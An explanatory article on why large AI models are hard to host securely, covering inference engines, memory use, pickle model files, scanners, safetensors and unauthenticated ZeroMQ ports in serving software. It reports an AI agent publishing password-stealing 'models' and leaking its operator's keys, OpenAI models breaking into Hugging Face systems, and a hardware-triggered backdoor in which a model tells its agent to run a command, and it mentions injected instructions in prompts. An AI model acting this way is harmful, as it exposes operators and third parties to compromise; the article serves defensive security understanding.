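# Why large AI models are hard to host safely

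## What conventional hosting assumes and what a large model needs

Hosting a program means running it on computers that other people can reach over a network, and keeping it available while they use it. Most people use large AI models this way. They type a question into a web page or an app, the text travels to a data centre, and a copy of the model there computes a reply. The model consists of numbers called weights, which the developer fixed during training. A large language model has from about a billion to many hundreds of billions of weights. It reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word.

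Data centres run large AI models on software with a basic design meant for much smaller programs, such as web shops and payment systems. That design suits these models badly because they are big, nobody can tell from their weights what they will do, and they need a lot of scarce, expensive hardware. The mismatch causes security holes, outages, and sometimes wrong answers that set off no alarm.

### Five assumptions of conventional hosting

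A typical web service runs as many identical copies of one program. Engineers package each copy in a container, which bundles the program with everything it depends on. The operating system isolates containers from one another, although those on the same machine share its core, the kernel. Engineers manage the machines as a single group, called a cluster, and a program such as Kubernetes decides which machine runs each container. A load balancer passes each incoming request to one of the copies. Customers or users who share the hardware or software are called tenants.

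This arrangement rests on five assumptions, which engineers seldom write down together because for ordinary web software they mostly hold.

1. **Processes are small and replaceable.** The Twelve-Factor App's *IX. Disposability*, part of a set of design rules for web software, asks for processes that can start or stop "at a moment's notice" and that ideally need only a few seconds to get ready. If a copy fails, the cluster starts another.
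2. **Requests are independent and similar in cost.** One customer's page view does not slow down another's, and a server can handle either in milliseconds, so it hardly matters which copy gets which request.
3. **People can inspect code and tell it apart from data.** A reviewer can read the program before it runs, and a customer's address or a product photo is never itself a program.
4. **Failures produce errors.** A broken copy crashes, stops responding or returns an error code. Monitoring software counts these events and alerts someone.
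5. **The operating system keeps tenants apart.** Different tenants' programs run as different processes, and the kernel stops one process from reading another's memory.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The app combines the contract and the question with the operator's standing instructions, and sends this text, called the prompt, to the data centre. There a load balancer picks a copy of the model. Ordinary balancers follow simple rules. CNCF's *Deep Dive into the Gateway API Inference Extension* (2025) lists several: taking the servers in turn, choosing the one with the fewest open requests, or using some attribute of the request to choose, so that similar requests go to the same server.

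The chosen copy runs an inference engine, the program that loads the weights, runs the model and returns its output. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, consists of several processes, according to its *Architecture Overview*. An API server receives the request and converts the text into tokens. An engine core queues requests and schedules them. The calculations run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and each GPU has its own worker process. A machine that runs one model on four GPUs therefore has six processes.

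The model then works in two phases, described in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced vLLM. In the first phase, called prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are already known, so the GPU can process them in parallel and uses its arithmetic units well. Prefill ends with the first token of the answer, and the user's wait until then is the time to first token. In the second phase, called decode, the model produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. At every step the GPU has to fetch all the weights from its memory but does relatively little arithmetic with them, so memory speed limits the speed of decoding and much of the chip's computing power sits idle.

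Decode would be far slower without stored intermediate results. Each layer of the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. To process a new token, a layer compares it with each earlier token's key to get a score, then averages the earlier values, weighted by those scores. Because the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, the engine stores them in a part of GPU memory called the KV cache (key-value cache) and computes only the new token's pair at each step.

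Batching makes use of the idle arithmetic units. Fetching the weights takes the same time whether the GPU uses them for one user or for fifty, so the engine runs many users' requests through the model together. Current engines form a new batch at every step. *Inside vLLM*, Gordic's walk-through of that engine's code as of August 2025, describes a three-stage loop in which the engine chooses the requests for the step, runs the model once, then returns the new tokens and removes finished requests. A new request can join at the next step if there is enough memory for it. The engine also splits long prompts into pieces, because otherwise a single contract of several hundred pages could delay the next word for every other user.

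How many requests fit into a batch depends mainly on the memory left for the KV cache, and early engines wasted most of it. Because the length of an answer isn't known in advance, they reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest answer possible. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4 to 38.2 percent of the cache memory in such systems held data for actual tokens. Their solution, PagedAttention, is based on how operating systems manage memory. The engine divides the cache into small blocks of equal size, 16 tokens each by default in vLLM today, and keeps a table of where each request's blocks are. It assigns blocks as the text grows, so only a request's last block can be partly empty. This method let vLLM serve two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems at the same delay, and this kind of memory management is now common.

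Blocks also make it easy to reuse work. Thousands of prompts to one chatbot begin with the same instructions, and their keys and values are identical up to the first differing token. With prefix caching, the engine computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each full block together with everything before it. When a hash from a new prompt matches a stored one, the engine reuses that block and skips that part of prefill. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes the technique as "almost a free lunch" and names OpenAI and Anthropic among the providers that use it. In vLLM it is on by default and works across users, so an unusually quick first token can reveal that someone else has sent the same text.

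The engine converts each new token into text and usually sends it to the user immediately, which is why chatbot answers appear word by word. When the model produces a special end token or the answer reaches its length limit, the engine returns the request's blocks to the common pool.

### The memory arithmetic

A model with 70 billion parameters (also called weights), stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 GB. The H100, the GPU on which Meta trained its Llama 3 models, has 80 GB of memory, so one GPU can't hold the weights, let alone the additional data needed to serve users. The weights do fit on an ordinary portable drive, and anyone who copies them has the model.

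The KV cache comes on top. Its size per token is:

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. A head is one of several units in a layer that compare and average in parallel, and the head dimension is the length of their vectors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 80 layers and 8 key-value heads for the 70-billion-parameter version, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB. A conversation of the maximum length the model accepts, 131,072 tokens, takes up about 43 GB.

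Sharing between attention heads already keeps these figures down. Each layer of the model has 64 heads, and each group of eight shares one set of keys and values. If every head kept its own, a token would take up 2.6 MB and the longest conversation about 344 GB. Kwon and colleagues did the same calculation for OPT, an older model with only 13 billion parameters and no such sharing, and got 800 KB per token, more than twice the figure for the much larger Llama.

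Two 80 GB GPUs can hold the weights with 20 GB to spare, enough for about 61,000 tokens, or less than half of one full-length conversation. Four GPUs leave 180 GB, enough for four conversations of maximum length or about 270 of 2,000 tokens each. In practice they hold somewhat fewer, because the engine also needs working memory. Many operators store each number in one byte, which halves the memory used by both the weights and the cache but reduces precision somewhat.

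There are two main ways to split a model over several GPUs. Tensor parallelism cuts every layer into slices, one per GPU, and the GPUs have to combine their partial results repeatedly during each step. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of whole layers and passes the intermediate results from one GPU to the next. Tensor parallelism needs very fast connections, so vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* recommends it within a machine and suggests adding pipeline parallelism when a model has to span several machines. vLLM's architecture guide gives the example of a model with 405 billion parameters, whose 810 GB of weights are split over sixteen H100s at about 50 GB each. With eight GPUs to a machine, a single copy of this model occupies two machines and stops working if either one fails.

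Cluster software had no good way to represent a program like that. Google Cloud describes an addition to Kubernetes, LeaderWorkerSet, that treats a group of machines as one copy of a model and can run models of 671 billion parameters. Hardware makers have also moved towards bigger units. vLLM's blog has published results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs in one rack. More memory per unit makes it easier to meet the memory needs calculated above, though models and conversations have grown too.

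### Starting a copy

Large models fit poorly with the first assumption, that processes are small and replaceable, because their size makes them slow to load. Reading 140 GB from storage at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds, while a small web process starts in about a second or less.

The rate of 2 GB per second is realistic. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, started a model of 7 billion parameters, about 14 GB, from a local disk on a server that had never run it, and the weights took 6.9 seconds to load. But the whole start took 74.3 seconds, and most of that went on other things:

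| Stage | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Process start | The first process starts and imports its software libraries | 7.5 |
| Engine set-up | A second process imports the same libraries again and prepares the GPU | 17.2 |
| Model load | The weights move from disk to GPU memory | 6.9 |
| Compilation | A compiler turns the model's code into programs for the GPU | 24.4 |
| Cache sizing | A trial run shows how much memory is left for the KV cache | 12.6 |
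| Recording | The engine records the GPU commands of a decode step for quick replay | about 5.7 |

Across six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues found that starting took 57 to 85 seconds, with only 5 to 11 percent of that time spent loading weights. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) reports a similar share, 7 to 10 percent, on very fast storage. Both studies used fairly small models, and loading takes up a larger share of the start in larger ones. *Breaking the Ice* shows that loading time grows in direct proportion to a model's size, while the time for importing libraries stays the same. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) timed a 30-billion-parameter model in vLLM, and the stage that reads the weights took 58 of 107 seconds. They put the full start at around 160 seconds for models of about 70 billion parameters and around 300 seconds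 for those above 400 billion. Once such a model is running, the first token of an answer to a 1,000-token prompt arrives in under a second.

So an operator who loses a copy of the model waits minutes for a replacement, and an operator who needs more copies to meet sudden demand also waits minutes. Demand for models is very uneven. In the public records of real services that Kabakibo and colleagues analysed, the peak load was 2 to 20 times the average. A web company would keep spare copies running, but spare copies of a large model leave GPUs idle, and GPUs are the most expensive equipment in the building.

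Kim and colleagues cut startup times to between 11 and 21 seconds. In their system, the first server to start a model puts the weights and compiled code into a memory pool that the whole cluster shares, and every server keeps a half-started engine ready. They tested it on two servers with an emulated pool, so a large cluster may behave differently. The design uses extra memory, and it also requires previously independent servers to trust one another, because each runs compiled code that another server produced.

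### Many users on one engine

Because the hardware is scarce, every operator has to process requests in batches. Batching weakens the second assumption, that requests are independent and need similar resources, and the fifth, that the operating system keeps tenants apart.

Requests to a large model vary widely in how much memory they use. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a conversation of 2,000 tokens occupies about 0.7 GB of cache, and one of maximum length occupies 43 GB, about 65 times as much. Nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. Istio, a project for managing traffic between web services, contrasts requests to large models with conventional ones, which are quick and leave nothing behind on the server. A load balancer that assigns requests to machines in turn can easily send three very large ones to the same machine while another is nearly idle.

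Kubernetes' *Introducing Gateway API Inference Extension* (2025) presents a balancer that checks each server's queue and memory use before choosing where to send a request. The project tested it with ten copies of a Llama 2 model at 100 to 1,000 requests per second. Total output was about the same as with the standard method, but the slowest requests had shorter delays once traffic rose above 400 to 500 requests per second and GPU memory began to fill up. Better routing thus helps with requests that need different amounts of work, but it does not make them independent, since requests on the same server still compete for memory. When the cache is full, the engine discards the blocks of some requests and computes them again later, which vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* warns can lengthen the delay. A user who sent one short question may therefore wait because somebody else's long document filled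 the cache.

Gordic's walk-through shows that the operating system does little to keep tenants apart. At each step the engine joins the tokens of all current requests into one long "super sequence". Position numbers and attention masks (lists of which tokens may take account of which others) keep each user's text separate within it. The kernel would stop one process from reading another's memory, but here a single process per GPU holds the text of every tenant in the batch. Their separation therefore depends on the engine's own bookkeeping being right every time.

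An operator could restore the old boundary by giving each tenant a separate engine. For the model above, each tenant would then need at least two GPUs and another 140 GB of weights, and most of that capacity would be idle most of the time. A large company might pay for this, but a free chatbot cannot give each of its millions of users a separate engine.

### Numbers that nobody can read

Opacity makes the remaining two assumptions less reliable. The fourth assumption is that failures produce errors. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has 128,000 tokens in Llama 3, and the engine picks one, usually with some randomness. If a fault in the chip or the software makes the calculation slightly wrong, the result is in most cases still a list of probabilities, so the engine picks a token and the server reports success. Ordinary monitoring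 catches some faults, such as running out of memory, because they cause a crash. But software that counts error codes won't detect that a model has become a little worse at arithmetic or now and then picks an odd word. Comparing today's answer with yesterday's isn't enough to detect this either, because the randomness makes answers differ even without a fault. Someone has to measure the quality of many answers, which is slow and still leaves some uncertainty.

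The third assumption, that people can inspect code and tell it apart from data, fails for both a model's weights and its prompt. A reviewer can learn roughly what a web program does by reading its code, but can't learn what a model does by reading 140 GB of weights. A checksum can prove that a file is the one its developer published, but not how the model will behave. In the prompt, the operator's instructions and the contract a user wants summarised reach the model as one sequence of tokens. If the contract contains a sentence worded as an instruction, nothing in the format marks it as text to summarise rather than follow.

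Even the part that people can read has become hard to review. The first vLLM engine, in 2023, had about 8,500 lines of Python and 2,000 in lower-level languages. By version 0.10, in 2025, it had about 280,000 lines of Python, according to a count by Kabakibo and colleagues. Compilation at start-up also generates GPU programs that no person wrote. Some file formats for sharing weights can hold instructions as well as numbers, so opening what looks like a data file may run a stranger's program.

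## Model files that run code when they are opened

Most organisations that host a large model use one that someone else trained. They download it from a model hub, a public site where developers share models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, held 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). A server opens the model's files each time it starts a copy of the model. These servers often hold passwords for cloud storage, databases and other machines, and anyone who can get a program to run while the files are being opened can take those passwords.

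### How a pickle file works

A running model consists of objects in Python, the programming language of most AI software. These objects are arrays of numbers and the structures that hold them together. Saving the model turns them into bytes, and opening it turns the bytes back into objects, a step called deserialization. Python's built-in format for this is pickle, which can save nearly any object because a pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the object rather than a description of it.

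Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, explain the process. Opening a pickle file starts a small interpreter, which reads the instructions one by one and keeps unfinished work on a stack, a pile of items that it adds to and takes from at the top. For an ordinary model it goes roughly like this:

1. An import instruction fetches a function by name from Python's libraries, for example the one that creates an ordered dictionary.
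2. Other instructions put that function's inputs on the stack.
3. A call instruction runs the function on those inputs and puts the result on the stack.
4. Further instructions fill the new object, entering each array of weights under its name.
5. A stop instruction returns the item at the top of the stack, which is the finished model.

Pickle is dangerous because it does not limit which functions a file can import. A file can import a function from Python's libraries that passes text to the operating system as a command. The interpreter calls that function while loading the file, before anyone has sent the model a prompt. The file's remaining instructions can then rebuild a working model, so the user notices nothing. Some inference engines also send pickled objects between machines over a network, which carries the same risk.

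Python's manual warns against opening pickle files from strangers, but AI developers adopted the format anyway. *PickleFuzzer* cites an estimate that 80 percent of openly shared models used it in 2023. According to a count it also cites, monthly downloads from repositories (model folders on the hub) with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Newer models use the format less. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 (9.3 percent). One of those files, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

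### Why the file is hard to check

A reviewer can learn nothing useful from the weights, so only the pickle instructions are left to check. These take up far less space, and tools can list them, but the list is hard to judge. Qin and colleagues point out that some harmless models, including many YOLO object-detection models, import functions that an attacker could also use. Whether such a function is dangerous depends on its inputs and on what earlier instructions did.

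Ordinary malware scanners mostly look for patterns from known malicious programs. A pickle attack can avoid those patterns by containing only a single command that downloads the malware from elsewhere. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested three new attacks by uploading samples to Hugging Face, which checks files with the antivirus program ClamAV and with VirusTotal, a service that combines dozens of antivirus engines. Neither ClamAV nor VirusTotal flagged any of the samples. Only one of VirusTotal's 77 engines flagged an older attack that researchers had already published.

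Security companies have built scanners for model files. Most of these extract a file's imports and compare them with lists of permitted or forbidden functions. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) describes such lists as inherently incomplete, which makes sense because anyone can publish a new Python package with a function that runs commands.

A scanner also reads the file with different code from the program that later loads it, and attackers can exploit any difference in how the two interpret it. Vectra AI's *LLM security* describes two malicious models, found on a hub in February 2025, that were compressed in an unusual archive format the scanner failed to handle. Four similar flaws in one widely used scanner entered the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities, in February and March 2025. One of them let a slightly altered archive crash the scanner but still load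 normally.

### How often scanners miss an attack

Malicious models seem to be rare. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face by April 2025 and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, though a suspicious model is not necessarily malicious. Pradhan and colleagues cite one research project that collected 91 malicious models from a search of about 760,000 and another that found 14 among 12,793.

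To measure evasion, Pradhan and colleagues planted malicious instructions in 1,000 harmless models in three different ways, which gave 3,000 malicious files. They ran five open-source tools on these and on 3,000 untouched models. Their strongest variant escaped 63 percent of the scans, but the figure is an average over tools with very different results:

| Tool | How it judges a file | Strongest variant caught (of 1,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) |
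|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Lists of permitted and forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | List of permitted functions, plus analysis of how data moves | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loading | Refuses functions outside a fixed list | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches what it does | 821 | 0 |

Fickling caught every malicious model, but it also flagged 94 percent of the harmless ones, and few people would keep heeding its warnings. ModelTracer did well at both catching malicious models and clearing harmless ones, but it has to open a file to check it, so it needs an isolated machine.

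The 63 percent figure probably overstates the danger from the model file itself, because this variant works only if the victim also installs a software package from the attacker, which already puts the attacker's code on the machine. The other two variants are in some ways more worrying because the open-source versions of PickleScan and ModelScan missed all 2,000 of those files, although restricted loading stopped every one. Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan did flag the samples of these two variants that the researchers uploaded.

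Scanners also raise false alarms. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, and they classed as harmless all 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. Their own scanner, DITTO, follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones and classifies each import by how the file uses it. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught every attack and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the harmless models. That is a large improvement, but the test contained only attacks its designers already knew about, and attackers can test new files against any publicly available scanner.

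### Restricted loading

PyTorch, the library that most model developers use, has a restricted loading mode. This mode replaces the general pickle interpreter with one that accepts only the functions needed to load a plain set of weights, such as those for rebuilding arrays and dictionaries, and stops with an error at anything else. Users had to turn this mode on themselves until version 2.6 made it the default in January 2025.

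The change protects people who have never heard of pickle, but it blocks some legitimate models. Pradhan and colleagues cite a test in which the mode rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face. Anyone who needs one of these has to add its functions to the list or switch the restriction off, and some well-known model providers tell users to switch it off. *PickleBall* (2025) presents a tool that analyses a library's code to find the functions its models need and permits only those. According to Qin and colleagues, the tool still failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models, 36 of them from the YOLO family.

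Restricted loading has also had a serious bug. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier a malicious file could run commands even with the restriction on. It rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The researcher Ji'an Zhou found the flaw. The advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, notes that PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe. The flaw therefore exposed people who had taken the recommended precaution. Version 2.6 fixed it, but a restricted loader still runs instructions from an untrusted file, though fewer of them, so its safety depends on every permitted function being free of exploitable bugs.

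### A format without instructions

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, does away with the instructions altogether. Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the reference documentation, specifies three parts. The right-hand column shows what they contain in SmolLM-135M, a small language model:

| Part of the file | Content | In SmolLM-135M |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 bytes | The length of the header, as a whole number | 30,368 |
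| Header | For each array: its name, number type, dimensions, and where its data starts and ends | Token table: 32-bit numbers, 49,152 × 576, from 0 to 113,246,208 |
| Everything after that | The numbers themselves, as raw bytes | The weights |

The header is in JSON, a plain text notation that can express names, numbers and lists but not function calls. A loader reads the length, then the header, then copies each stretch of bytes into an array, without running anything from the file.

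The loader can also check that the header is consistent. In the example, 49,152 × 576 numbers at 4 bytes each take up 113,246,208 bytes, which matches the stated end of the data. The source code on Docs.rs includes errors for sizes that do not match, invalid positions and headers over 100 MB. Without these checks, a false position might make the loader read or write the wrong part of memory. Such a bug is still possible, but the loader is much simpler than a pickle interpreter and so easier to get right.

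The layout also lets programs read part of a file without loading the rest. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows how to fetch only the first 8 bytes and the header of a model on the web, which is enough to list its arrays without downloading the weights. When several GPUs share a model, each worker can read just the slices it needs.

Converting an old model to safetensors requires opening its pickle file one last time, so the conversion should run on an isolated machine. Safetensors files also store only arrays and some descriptive text, so the server's instructions for what to calculate with them have to come from somewhere else.

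### Code shipped beside the weights

For common designs, the loading library contains the code, and a short configuration file supplies details such as the number of layers. New designs often need new code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that represents word positions in a new way. Its developers have to publish Python code with the weights, or every user would have to rewrite that code. The researchers analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five model hubs, and they consider manual review impractical at this scale.

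Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs such code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. The code can then do anything the user can do, whatever format the weights are in, and attackers exploit this. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from 24 November 2026 that the security company JFrog uncovered. An AI agent published a supposed Llama model whose files were a password-stealing program. The agent ran the program on its own machine and leaked its operator's keys. Five hours later, the same account published a second "model" that had no weights, and Hugging Face's checks did not flag it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

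Leaving the option off has not always been enough either. On 4 June 2026, the company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw that let a malicious model run code with the option off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces the flaw to the configuration file. Transformers copied every entry in that file into its own settings, including an internal one that model publishers were never meant to control. This setting could name a repository with faster GPU code for part of the model, and the library downloaded and ran any Python code it found there without checking whether the user had turned the option on.

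Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions between August 2025 and March 2026, when Hugging Face released the fix. But the attack also needed an optional package called `kernels`, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in that period. The smaller figure is the better guide to how many machines were at risk, although neither is a count of machines, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. `kernels` is common on GPU servers, which attackers would most want to reach. Almost three months after the fix, about 23 percent of weekly Transformers downloads were still of vulnerable versions.

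*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports several similar flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. In one case it fetched the configuration twice, so someone who changed the file in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two requests could get code past the check. The fix, released in May 2026, moved the check to the moment of loading. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (CERT/CC, 2026) describes a milder version of the problem in Transformers, which saved a repository's code to disk before asking for consent but waited for an answer before running it.

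Hugging Face's own systems have also run code from malicious data. In a breach that came to light in July 2026, according to Mascellino, OpenAI's models broke into the hub's production systems through the software that processes datasets. Vectra AI quotes the hub's account that a malicious dataset ran code on one server and the intruder moved from there to several internal clusters over a weekend.

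### Signing a model

Cryptographic signing lets an operator check who published a set of files and whether anyone has changed them since. The developer's software computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. The operator's software computes the hashes again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered a single weight or a line of the configuration, the check fails.

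The signature check has to read every byte, so it takes at least as long as reading the weights from storage. An operator who checks the files only on arrival avoids repeating this at every start, but won't notice if someone alters them later in storage. Operators also need a reliable way to learn which public key belongs to which developer.

Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways a harmful model can reach a user, and signing helps with each to a different degree. It works well when an attacker alters files on their way from the hub or in a local cache. When an attacker takes over a developer's account on the hub, signing helps only if the developer keeps the signing key somewhere else. It does little when an attacker copies a popular model, adds malicious code and publishes the result under a new name, because the attacker can sign the copy with their own key. The signature is then valid,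 so the user has to know not to trust this publisher.

### Harmful behaviour in the weights

Even a signed safetensors file with no custom code can contain a model trained to misbehave. This hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, usually appears only in response to a particular trigger, so ordinary tests can miss it.

The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes a backdoor, demonstrated by the security company CertiK, that is triggered by the computer the model runs on. CertiK's researchers loaded identical weights for one of Alibaba's Qwen models on two machines and gave both the same greeting. On a server with an NVIDIA A100 GPU, the model replied politely. On a MacBook, its output instructed the agent software around it to run a command, and the Calculator app opened.

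The Mac rounded extremely small numbers to zero and the server kept them, a difference that normally has little effect on an answer. CertiK trained the model so that this difference decided which of the two responses it gave. Every file check would give the same result on both machines, and an operator who tested the model only on the server would have seen nothing wrong. To find a backdoor like this by testing, an operator has to use the same hardware and software that will serve the model and happen to try the right prompt.

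The harm such a model can do depends on what the surrounding software allows. CertiK's demonstration needed an agent with permission to run commands. Without that permission, the same output would have been only text. Operators still cannot assume that text alone is harmless, because code that parses model output has also had flaws.

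## Internal services without a login: the ShadowMQ flaws and the attacks on Ray

Attackers who can send network messages to the processes that run a model don't always have to wait for someone to open a malicious model file. Several widely used inference engines, and some programs that manage GPU clusters, have run commands for anyone who could connect to them.

Users of a hosted model normally connect only to its API server, which usually requires a password or key. The other processes that run the model exchange messages through separate ports (numbered connection points on a machine), many of which require no login.

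### Why internal traffic has no login

When tensor parallelism splits a model over several GPUs, the GPUs usually combine their partial results twice in every layer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers, so each decoding step requires 160 exchanges. At 25 tokens per second, a step lasts 40 milliseconds. An extra 0.1 milliseconds per exchange would lengthen each step by 16 milliseconds.

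Other messages are less frequent but much bigger. Some operators run prefill and decode on separate machines, which is called disaggregated serving, and must send the KV cache from one to the other. For a 2,000-token prompt to the same model, that means moving about 655 MB before the answer can continue. The engine also has to send its worker processes instructions at every step about which requests to run.

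vLLM's *Security* describes all of this traffic between machines as "insecure by default". vLLM relies partly on PyTorch's library for distributed computing, which sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. The library also has no authorization protocol, "for performance reasons". This is intentional, because PyTorch's developers built the library for internal networks only.

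Performance only partly explains why these services have no login. Encrypting or signing every message would slow down communication, but processes can keep a connection open for hours, so checking a password once, when the connection opens, would add very little delay. A login is also inconvenient, because somebody has to create a secret, copy it to every machine and replace it if it leaks.

vLLM advises operators to put the machines on a network of their own and to block incoming connections to everything except the API server. Even a model on a single machine needs this protection, because one PyTorch component listens by default on all of the machine's network interfaces. Any computer that can reach the machine can then connect to it. A program can instead listen only on localhost, the address a machine uses to reach itself. But other machines can't connect to that address, so a model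 spread over several machines can't rely on it.

### ShadowMQ

In 2024 Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, examined Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack's processes communicated through ZeroMQ, a library that manages connections and message queues. They received messages with `recv_pyobj`, a function in ZeroMQ's Python version that immediately unpickles each message. Unpickling can run code, so anyone who could reach the port could take over the server with a single message.

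The researchers then looked at other engines and found nearly identical code in several of them. They named the pattern ShadowMQ. Their timeline gives these dates and responses:

| Software | Date | CVE | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | October 2024 | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | May 2025 | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine, without the flaw, the default |
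| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | May 2025 | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on each message (HMAC) |
| Max Server (Modular) | June 2025 | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack |
| SGLang | None given | None at the time | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research) | None given | None | No fix |

The researchers looked at Llama Stack first, but the other projects did not necessarily get the code from Meta. The copying that Oligo Security documented starts with vLLM. SGLang's vulnerable file opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang. Meta's and NVIDIA's programmers may have made the same mistake independently, since the library has the unsafe function built in and its documentation gives little warning.

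Copied code is a problem for security because fixes to the original don't automatically reach the copies. When vLLM's developers changed their engine, the copy in SGLang remained unchanged until somebody noticed it. A CVE entry for one project doesn't alert the users of another, even if the two share a file.

The fixes also differ in how much they protect. MessagePack and JSON can't express function calls, so a stranger's message in either format can't carry a program. However, programmers have to define how to write down each kind of object, which pickle did for them. With HMAC, the sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key. The receiver holds the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. This keeps strangers out but requires a key on every machine, and an attacker who gets into one machine can use its key to attack the rest. vLLM's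 change did not protect operators who kept running the old engine.

Oligo Security recorded demonstrations of attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server, but it reported no case of criminals using these flaws. Its researchers found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some clearly belonging to production inference servers. That figure is a poor measure of the danger, because many programs unrelated to AI use ZeroMQ, and a program behind an open port may not use pickle.

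### The same mistake in newer code

On 12 March 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published two more cases in SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060. The first was in the part that generates images and other media, and the second was in a form of disaggregated serving. Both features unpickled messages without checking who had sent them, but only operators who had switched on the feature were affected. Orca Security, which discovered the flaws, wrote at the time that SGLang's maintainers had not responded and that no fix existed. Version 0.5.10 had fixed both flaws by 7 April. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) recorded another unprotected ZeroMQ port in SGLang, in a different optional feature, with a severity of 9.1.

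Other projects had the same weakness. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) describes it in ktransformers, an engine for running large models on modest hardware, which left the port open on all network interfaces. Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121* covers AITER, a library for AMD's GPUs in which one process sends messages to many workers at once, so a single malicious message could run code on every machine that received it. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* traces a flaw in the LMDeploy engine to `recv_pyobj`, the same function Llama Stack used. LMDeploy checked that each message was of the expected type only after unpickling it, when any instructions inside had already run.

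The LMCache flaw shows how a safe default can fail in practice. LMCache stores KV caches outside the engine so that several engines can reuse them. In one mode, it runs as a separate server that engines reach through ZeroMQ. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October 2026, before any fix existed. The server unpickled part of a message before checking its type. JFrog rated the flaw's severity 9.8 for servers that other machines can reach.

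By default, LMCache's server listened only on localhost, so nobody could attack it from another machine. But an operator who wants several machines to share a cache has to change that setting, and LMCache's own Kubernetes example opened the port on every network interface, which removed that protection. The official container images also ran the program as root, the account with full rights.

Version 0.5.6 fixed the flaw by 16 October. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), the developers replaced pickle with MessagePack and a list of permitted message types. They also changed the examples to listen on localhost and stopped running the containers as root. Because the message format changed, operators probably have to upgrade the cache server and its engines together.

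The first vulnerable version of LMCache dates from October 2025, a year after Meta had removed the same flaw from Llama Stack and five months after the disclosure in vLLM. Programmers were still writing or adopting this pattern after its dangers were public, so leftover old code can't be the only reason the flaw persists.

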